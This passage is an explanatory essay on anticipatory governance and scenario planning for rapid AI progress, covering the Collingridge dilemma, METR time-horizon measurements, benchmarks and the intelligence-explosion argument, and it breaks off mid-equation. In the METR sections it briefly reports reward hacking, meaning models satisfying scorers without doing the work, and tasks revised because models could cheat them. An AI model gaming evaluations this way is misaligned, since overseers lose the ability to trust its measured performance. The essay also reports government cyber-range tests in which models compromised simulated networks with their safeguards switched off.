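# Anticipatory Governance and Scenario Planning for Rapid Growth in AI Capabilities

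## What it means to prepare for AI before its abilities are known

Anticipatory governance means using foresight to build institutions, information and options before anyone knows what a technology's effects will be. Governments and researchers apply the idea to AI, often together with scenario planning, which tests plans against several possible futures. They do this mainly because a new agency, law or emergency plan can take years to put in place, and experts disagree about what AI systems will be able to do by then. If a government waits for them to agree, firms, hospitals and its own departments may already depend on the systems it wanted to regulate.

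Much of this planning concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers increasingly use them as AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human help. Some of these tasks are part of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Using AI for this work, called AI R&D automation, could shorten the time planners have to prepare.

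### The timing problem

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a society can easily change its course but does not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is part of the economy, and changing it is slow and costly. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes a line from the book: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908, a government could easily have changed its design or use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

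The late stage is hard because of entrenchment, which is only partly financial. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), describe Collingridge's "hedging circle" among energy planners. The planners forecast generous growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. Collingridge also argued that technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure resist correction, and studied nuclear power and the US space shuttle among other cases. Frontier AI partly fits this description. A developer can quickly replace a model, but can't quickly replace the data centres behind it or change the habits of people who rely on it.

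The "pacing problem" is a narrower complaint that legislatures take years to pass laws while the technology moves on. The 2018 essay treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of this problem, but they differ because a parliament that could legislate overnight would still not know, early on, what to legislate about. Faster procedure helps with the pacing problem, but the dilemma calls for better information or for decisions that are easy to reverse.

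The European Union tried to avoid both problems by drafting its AI Act (2024) as a "future-proof" law that would regulate the uses and effects of AI rather than particular techniques. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) described that durability as already weakening when the European Commission proposed loosening the rules in a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. The paper attributed the proposal to geopolitical competition, which no choice of wording could have prevented. The amendments took effect in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

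Societies sometimes escape the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that societies have managed risk better when people understood how a technology, even a new one, causes harm, when builders could design precautions into equipment and routines, and when the danger came from research itself rather than later use. They have done worse when the harm depended on how people and politicians responded to an innovation, and when the innovation was a diffuse, loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI looks like a hard case on both counts. Danger that arises inside a developer's laboratory before release may be an exception, because it resembles the research risks that societies have handled fairly well.

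Collingridge's own answer to the dilemma was to keep decisions correctable rather than to improve prediction. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer choices with low fixed costs, favour technologies whose mistakes can be found quickly and repaired cheaply, and keep looking for mistakes after a technology is established. Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but neglect most of these remedies. They also object that Collingridge gives no method for deciding who counts as affected by a technology, or for giving those people real influence.

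### What anticipatory governance adds

The term "anticipatory governance" is used in at least three fields, with somewhat different meanings. In science policy, the standard definition comes from David Guston of Arizona State University. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) describes a society-wide capacity to act on many kinds of information and manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Guston divides it into foresight, public engagement and integration, and traces its early history through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US research programme. The hope was that scientists, engineers, officials and citizens would think about their own part in a technology while they could still change it.

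Leon Fuerth came to the idea while serving in the White House as national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore. His *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009) lists four components: a system for producing foresight, a network that connects it to policymaking, feedback that measures how policies perform, and an institutional culture open to unwelcome news. The second and third matter most. Fuerth observes that the US government already had plenty of foresight. The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the government, sometimes drew on hundreds of scholars for a single study, but the results seemed to have little effect on officials' thinking because crises took up their attention.

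The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) for regulators and science ministries. The framework has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (scanning for early signs and assessing technologies), engagement with stakeholders, agile regulation, and international cooperation. The OECD asks governments to move from managing technological risks to "getting ahead" of developments, and notes that the release of generative AI surprised many. It has since built a toolkit for neurotechnology on the framework and, with the World Health Organization, a tool for assessing new health technologies.

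Preparing for AI before its abilities are known differs from two older approaches to new technology. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm, and stronger versions require developers to show that a product is safe before they proceed. The opposite approach lets firms build and customers choose, while courts and regulators deal with harms as they appear. Each approach faces one half of Collingridge's dilemma. A precautionary government restricts early, on poor information, and may give up large benefits. A government that waits has better information but less power to use it, which is tolerable when harms are small, traceable and reversible. Competition does not reliably keep alternatives open either. Collingridge thought that rivals often compete to perfect the same line of development and stop exploring others.

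In anticipatory governance, a government delays deciding how to regulate a technology but starts building the capacity to make and enforce that decision now. This might include hiring staff who can test a system, creating a legal duty to report incidents, or establishing a power to halt a release. The government may eventually ban the technology, regulate it lightly or leave it unregulated. It may also take precautions along the way, such as a temporary hold during testing, so anticipatory governance overlaps with the precautionary approach. The two differ mostly in what a government does by default while the technology's abilities are unknown.

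The case for anticipatory governance rests more on argument than on measured results. The OECD assessed Finland in 2021 and 2022 and found considerable gaps in its anticipatory capacity, even though it regards Finland's foresight system as one of the most advanced in the world. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in mid-2024 and found agreement that the durability of AI rules will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on their technical details or scope. The panel also thought the most desirable policies, such as greater citizen participation, were among the less likely to happen. The panel was small and included almost no one from industry, but its view on enforcement fits Fuerth's experience that institutions fail to act on foresight more often than they lack it.

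Another objection is political. In an editorial in *Science & Technology Studies*, Aykut et al. warn that expert work on the future can narrow the range of futures that people consider open to them. Guston responds to a related charge, that researchers who work closely with technologists become complicit in their overconfidence. He argues that including people whom earlier debates excluded will not solve the problem of governing technology, but can shift its direction.

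### Forecasts, scenarios and exercises

A forecast estimates how likely an event is or when it will happen. A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, which planners use to test their plans rather than to predict it. In an exercise, people make decisions as if a scenario were happening. For example, a forecaster might estimate a 10% chance of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid within two years. A scenario writer would describe how the attack begins, which regions lose power and what the grid's operators know at each hour. In an exercise, ministers and operators would work through that scenario together and might discover that none of them has the authority to disconnect the affected systems.

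Scenarios and exercises developed together. In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, ran games in which players worked through nuclear crises, and they borrowed the word "scenario" from theatre and film. Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who did most to spread the method, later co-founded the Hudson Institute. Its paper *The Use of Scenarios* calls plausibility a great virtue in a scenario but warns planners against keeping to the most probable or conventional course of events, because real events often seem implausible before they happen.

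The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business, and its planner Pierre Wack wrote the best-known account. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail at turning points, when people need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent economists was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

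Shell's first attempts at scenario planning did not work. In France, Wack's team built four scenarios by combining two possible values for the supply of natural gas with two for the government's oil policy. Managers could not act on these scenarios because they only described uncertainties the managers already knew about. The team improved its method by separating what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning the consequences of things that had already happened. Wack gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which one can say with confidence that floods will reach the cities downstream within days. Shell's planners then studied the oil producers one at a time. They concluded that Iran, whose reserves would begin to fall, would want higher prices more than higher output, and that steady growth in the supply of cheap oil was close to impossible.

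According to Wack, this prepared Shell's managers for the oil crisis of 1973, though not for its date. This is one company's success, reported by the man who ran the programme. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, begins earlier, with an exercise Kahn led at the Hudson Institute in 1967. It reports that Shell circulated its early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, and used later ones to promote a future in which multinational oil companies still had a leading place. A scenario can be both a good test of a plan and a piece of persuasion, which is worth remembering when AI companies or campaigners write one.

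There is also no single agreed technique for scenario planning. Bradfield, Wright and colleagues (2005), in *The origins and evolution of scenario techniques in long range business planning*, repeat another writer's description of the field as "methodological chaos". Governments, including the United Kingdom's, have still adopted the approach for AI.

### Deep uncertainty and two ways to plan

Wack's managers were used to risk. They drilled for oil without knowing what they would find, but they could estimate the odds from geology. Advanced AI seems to involve deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the full range of outcomes. Convergence Analysis, a research group, cites a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction contests, incentives to persuade one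 another. After months of debate, the two groups' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI had still not converged. Disagreement also extends to other questions that matter for policy. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, uses the term "strategic parameters" for the facts that determine which policies are suitable, such as how fast AI will develop, who will build it first and when intervention is workable. Disagreement about these facts leads to disagreement about which policies to adopt.

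The usual style of public planning, predict-then-act, needs the probabilities. Planners list the risks, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and spend first where the product of the two is highest:

expected loss = probability × loss if it happens

Ranking risks by expected loss is difficult when experts disagree widely about how likely a risk is. Suppose a flood has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and would cost £1 billion, so its expected loss is £50 million. Suppose also that an AI-related disaster would cost £10 billion, and one group of experts puts its yearly chance at 0.1% while another says 10%. The disaster's expected loss is then either £10 million, a fifth of the flood's, or £1 billion, twenty times the flood's. Averaging the two gives about £500 million, an estimate that neither group believes. The method also leaves out risks that nobody has thought of.

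Monitor-and-adapt planners start instead with a proposed measure, test it against many different futures and look for those in which it fails. They prefer robust measures, meaning those that are useful in most plausible futures, and avoid commitments that would be hard to undo. Then they choose signs to watch, decide in advance how to respond to each, and revise the plan as the signs appear. Collingridge's preference for correctable decisions and Fuerth's feedback systems are examples of this approach. So are "radical optionality", a proposal that governments build capacity before they write detailed rules for AI, and capability-based planning, in which emergency planners ask what a government must be able to do in a crisis, whatever its cause.

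Predict-then-act is still appropriate where the historical record is good, as with floods. It also forces a government to rank its spending and give its reasons, which monitor-and-adapt does not. Under monitor-and-adapt, almost any precaution looks useful in some future, so the list of preparations can grow without limit, and a minister can avoid hard choices by calling the delay adaptation. A measure that performs tolerably in every future may not be the best choice in any of them. In a draft flow chart, the McGuinness Institute (2026), a New Zealand think tank, suggests as a rule of thumb using cost-benefit and sensitivity analysis for problems with a single variable and scenarios for problems with several. That seems slightly off, because cost-benefit analysis fails even with one variable if experts' estimates of it differ a hundredfold, as in the example above.

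Monitor-and-adapt works only if the warning comes before the harm by at least as long as the response takes. If a warning sign appears six months before the harm, but the response needs new legislation, trained inspectors and secure testing facilities that might take two years, watching for the sign achieves very little. A government has to begin the slow parts of the response before the sign appears, and how many it should start now depends on how fast AI capabilities are growing.

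## The capability trends cited as grounds for preparing

People who want governments to start preparing early usually cite a measured trend, most often a chart from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. The chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown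 in AI development, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders have joined.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

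Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools and work over many steps, and runs it six times on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reviewers then look for reward hacking and correct the scores. Reward hacking is when a model satisfies the scorer without doing the work.

METR then fits a curve that predicts success from task length. If a task takes a person *t* minutes and the model completes it with probability *p*, the curve is:

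log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α sets how well the model does on one-minute tasks, and β sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷ minutes, or a little over two hours. At 80% success the left side is log 4, about 1.39, and the same model's horizon is about 26 minutes. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons, and they have grown at similar rates.

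A two-hour horizon describes a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and an AI agent that completes such a task is typically several times faster. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the work, so "two hours" means two hours for a freelancer or new hire. An employee who already knew the project might need much less.

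### From one hour to 27 hours

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

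| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | January 2026 set |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour | January 2026 set |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.6 hours | January 2026 set |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5.3 hours | January 2026 set |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | January 2026 set |
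| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | new, harder set |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228. METR removed 15 tasks and altered 53, in some cases because the instructions were confusing or a model could cheat the scorer. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% from 2.3 hours, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With the old models lower and the new ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two calculations used mostly the same models. The November figures use another new task set. As a rough check, going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. That is a little slower than METR's fitted rate and much faster than the original rate of one doubling every seven months.

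METR needed harder tasks because the models had become too capable for the old ones, and in May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The problem had already affected a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the prediction was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the prediction, though it comes from different tasks. One new estimate is a poor reason to change a plan when a model is near the top of what a test can measure.

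METR's estimate of the growth rate is more robust than its estimates of individual time horizons. METR treats each task's human time as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation without that assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. It remains untested whether METR's stronger professionals tended to take the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

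Other measures also point to faster growth. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for acceleration since 2023 in four measures and found strong evidence in three, including METR's horizon. In the best-fitting pattern, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed a separate trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

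### Extrapolating to a month of work

A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month. To get there from 27 hours, the horizon has to grow 5.9-fold, which is about 2.6 doublings:

2.6 doublings × 3.6 months ≈ 9 months

2.6 doublings × 7 months ≈ 18 months

Counting from November 2026, a model would reach a month-long horizon around August 2027 at the recent rate, or May 2028 at the older one. A government that started a two-year programme of legislation, recruitment and building today would finish it after both dates.

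The estimate depends on the starting point. If the true horizon is lower by a factor of 2.3, or about 12 hours, the recent growth rate gives 14 months instead of nine. If it is higher by the same factor, the estimate is five months. An error of that size changes the estimate less than the choice between the two growth rates does.

Extrapolating METR's trend assumes that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of slowing. But developers have recently spent a fast-growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That share cannot keep growing indefinitely, so progress could slow. Automating AI R&D could instead speed it up.

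METR's curve also treats every tenfold increase in human time as the same step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated difficulty from the results of 26 models, and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, and some of the early growth on the chart looks more impressive than it was. Their result can't be relied on at 160 hours, because it is based on the older task set. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or more.

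If all these assumptions hold, a model would complete about half of a set of well-specified software tasks that would each take a newcomer a month. METR warns against reading such a figure as the ability to do a month of someone's job.

### Reasoning, science and autonomy

Time horizons mostly describe software work, so planners need separate measures for other abilities. One closely watched test of mathematical reasoning was Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The best model scored about 5% at the tier's release in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A government that saw the 5% score and decided to wait for a stronger signal would have had little more than a year before the 97.6% result.

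Some of the clearest gains in science are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. The Xena Project (November 2026) found in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the withdrawals were over a sign error.

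A correct proof is worth having no matter how many other attempts fail, so a 9% success rate can be useful in mathematics even though it would be poor on most benchmarks. Sorting good results from bad ones is harder in biology and chemistry, because someone usually has to run the experiment. Progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI will advance those fields.

The Remote Labor Index tests autonomy by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is some of the better evidence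 that the gains extend beyond tidy coding problems, although the best agent still fell short on nearly six projects in ten.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures autonomy in a more dangerous setting by having models try to break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. By December two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network, unaided, in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) lists conditions that favoured the models: the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access. A real company with a security team would be a harder target. But an earlier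 OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on the same network.

### Growth in training compute

Sevilla and Roldán (2024), in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, estimated that training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, grew four- to fivefold per year for frontier models from 2010 to May 2024. At that pace, compute doubles every five to six months and grows 16-fold to 25-fold in two years.

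No fixed rule converts compute into ability. Better training methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, and reasoning models also use a lot of it after training, while they work on a problem. The growth estimate also predates those models. It is useful to planners because growth on this scale requires chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can partly observe before a new model exists. If construction stalled, planners would have reason to doubt the nine-month extrapolation before any new test results came in.

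### Where the measurements mislead

Good tests quickly become saturated, which means the best models solve nearly all of the test and it can no longer measure progress. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months from its launch, and METR's method needed harder tasks after about the same time. Every replacement breaks the data series, so a government that relies on such a trend also relies on somebody continually paying for new tests.

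Contamination produces the opposite error, because a model that saw the questions or answers during training gets a score that overstates its ability. To limit this, METR keeps some tasks private and tests open-source models only through hosting companies that retain no data. An unsolved mathematics problem gives better protection because it has no published solution to memorise.

Reliability matters more for some harms than for others. A hospital cannot use a system that fails half the time, but a criminal may still find it useful. If each attempt at a task were an independent coin toss, an attacker with five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. GPT-5's results suggest the real figure is lower, because it failed every run on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and further attempts would probably have failed too. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring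 one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The most serious limit is that AI has improved faster on work a computer can check than on work that needs judgment. Reinforcement learning depends on a clear signal of success, such as a passed coding test, and choosing a research direction provides no such signal. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a Newsroom America article relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two newer METR tests that show the difference. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are still improving at both kinds of work, and METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar",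 up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR (2026) found the same unevenness when testing Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. The model was a substantial step up on checkable tasks, but METR thought, with some uncertainty, that it probably could not fully automate AI research.

The gap looks larger in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do.

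That conclusion is only partly right. Naam inferred the METR horizons in the comparison from an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than using measured ones, and some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible. METR has also never said that its horizons apply to all work. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a 33-fold gap is within the range it expects. The gap equals about five doublings, so if horizons for office work grew at METR's recent rate, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months. Naam replies that they are growing far more slowly, and cites OpenAI's internal figures from June to October 2026. If that pattern continues, it will be a strong objection to extrapolating from METR's chart, but the figures so far cover only four months at one company.

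Planners should use the capability trend that best fits the harm they are preparing for. It is easy to check whether an attacker has broken into a network, and AI is improving fastest on tasks with checkable results, so a government preparing for cyberattacks should plan on the recent doubling time. A government worried about AI replacing managers or civil servants probably has longer, because much of their work has no clear test of success.

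## The argument that AI-led research would leave little time to prepare

The nine-month extrapolation to a month of work assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent exponential rate. Automating AI R&D could break that assumption, because each generation of AI would help to build the next. The British mathematician Irving John Good described the extreme case in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design machines better than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, links this idea to "recursive self-improvement", the current term for AI that improves its own successors, and regards both as speculative.

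The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, make the fullest case for preparing now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It illustrates this pace by compressing the years 1925 to 2025 tenfold, so that the Manhattan Project starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would still think, negotiate and pass laws at their usual speed, so they would have as little time to make decisions as if they were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

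### Research effort from AI and from people

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution. They estimate its growth from two trends. Developers use about 4.5 times as much training compute each year, and better methods make that compute about three times as productive. Together these multiply "effective" training compute by more than ten a year, which they take to mean that a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper to run. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year:

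10 (cheaper to run) × 2.5 (more computing power) = 25-fold growth a year

Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. Twenty-fivefold annual growth in AI research effort is an increase of 2,400%, hence the claim that it is growing 600 times as fast. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio. AI effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort about every 18 years, which makes AI about 80 times as fast. The argument works with either ratio, because one year after matching human effort, AI would be contributing about 25 times as much research as people.

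The 25-fold figure may be too low because it leaves out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which Anthropic has informally estimated at another threefold a year, and counts all progress as more AI researchers rather than better ones. But it also assumes that AI's contribution grows in proportion to the number of copies running. This growth rate matters only once individual models can do research, because running more copies of a model that cannot choose sensible experiments does not produce a working research team.

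### When AI matches human researchers

In this argument, AI reaches parity with human researchers when it contributes as much as doubling their number would. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades and fairly likely within years. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 did little better than guessing, and 18 months later the best models outscored experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse also extrapolated METR's time horizons using the earlier doubling time of seven months, but the horizons have since doubled faster than that.

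Proponents of this argument accept that benchmarks leave out much of real research, such as working with other teams and waiting days for results. Nobody has a good measure of how many human researchers AI's contribution is equivalent to. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research and development, and they propose metrics to track it.

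If AI research effort really grew 25-fold a year, uncertainty about its starting level would matter little. Starting from 1% of human effort, AI would reach parity in about 17 months. Starting from 0.01%, it would take about 34 months. The larger doubt is whether models will acquire the skills they lack, such as judging which research directions are promising, because running more copies would not provide them.

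### A century of progress in a decade

More research does not produce proportionally more progress. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for duplicated research, and 2.4 accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. When research effort grows by 4% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

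To make progress ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years:

21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

To fit a century of progress into a decade, research effort must therefore grow roughly 600-fold over the decade, or a little under one doubling a year. In the paper's conservative scenario, training compute stops growing at parity and other improvements slow by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Under the paper's equation, this produces more than 300 years of progress at the old pace. In the aggressive scenario, AI research effort grows 25-fold a year.

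### Experiments, laboratories and institutions

This version of the equation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for physical work, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a 70% weight and laboratory work and equipment 30%, based on the share of US research spending that goes to labour. If the physical side does not grow at all, their equation requires a roughly 7,000-fold increase in thinking. They instead start from a 1,000-fold increase, which would be more than enough without physical limits, and assume that those limits raise the requirement tenfold. The resulting 10,000-fold increase is still a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

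The margin is so large partly because, in this kind of equation, enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. In practice, extra thinking cannot replace the time a two-year drug trial takes. In a footnote, they try a model less favorable to their argument, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, every tenfold increase in research effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. A ten million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times as fast by the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, progress averages only about seven times its original pace, so the decade brings about 70 years of progress, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that under this model "the case no longer seems clear".

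Blekhman objects in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. By the same reasoning, AI cannot make a project ten times as fast if the steps it cannot speed up take more than a tenth of the original time.

Scientists already report something similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This supports the bottleneck objection, but the scientists were using today's AI, so it doesn't show what would happen after parity. The finding about laboratories is more credible because two of the three organisations behind the report belong to a company that sells AI, which has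 little reason to understate its benefits.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, also treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most pressing question for science funders. AI has to choose between those ideas as well. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that every simulation or round of AI debate costs money. It adds that Google's Co-Scientist ranks biomedical hypotheses, but human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

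MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance fast enough to raise the average even if drug development stood still. They add that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations, and that investors would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform is for AI drug design, and the others include rapid synthesis, cell testing and mouse testing. This suggests that companies can shorten the physical steps but have to build a lot of equipment to do it.

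The reply about averages is weaker. The equation measures technology by productivity across the economy, and the paper concedes in another footnote that rapid progress in one field can shrink that field's share of the economy. Making a century's worth of mathematical progress in ten years would be remarkable, but few people would experience it as a century of progress. The tenfold claim is most plausible for software, mathematics and other work that needs little physical testing.

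Slow institutions would also delay the benefits of faster research. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice. Procedures like this would slow a government's response to new dangers as well, while someone building a weapon would not wait for approval. Slow institutions are therefore a good reason to doubt that living standards would rise rapidly, but they don't justify putting off preparation.

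### The software feedback loop

AI research is unusual because its product can do more AI research. If AI systems did all the work of improving AI software, better software would give developers more research effort from the same chips, and they could use that effort to improve the software again. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop.

Feedback alone does not guarantee acceleration. The Xerox 914, an early office photocopier from 1959, saved time for researchers everywhere, including the Xerox engineers designing the next copier. But the gain was too small to sustain the feedback loop, which died out almost at once.

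The outcome depends on a ratio, *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast. The next doubling of quality needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one. Dividing by the doubled speed gives the change in how long it takes:

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

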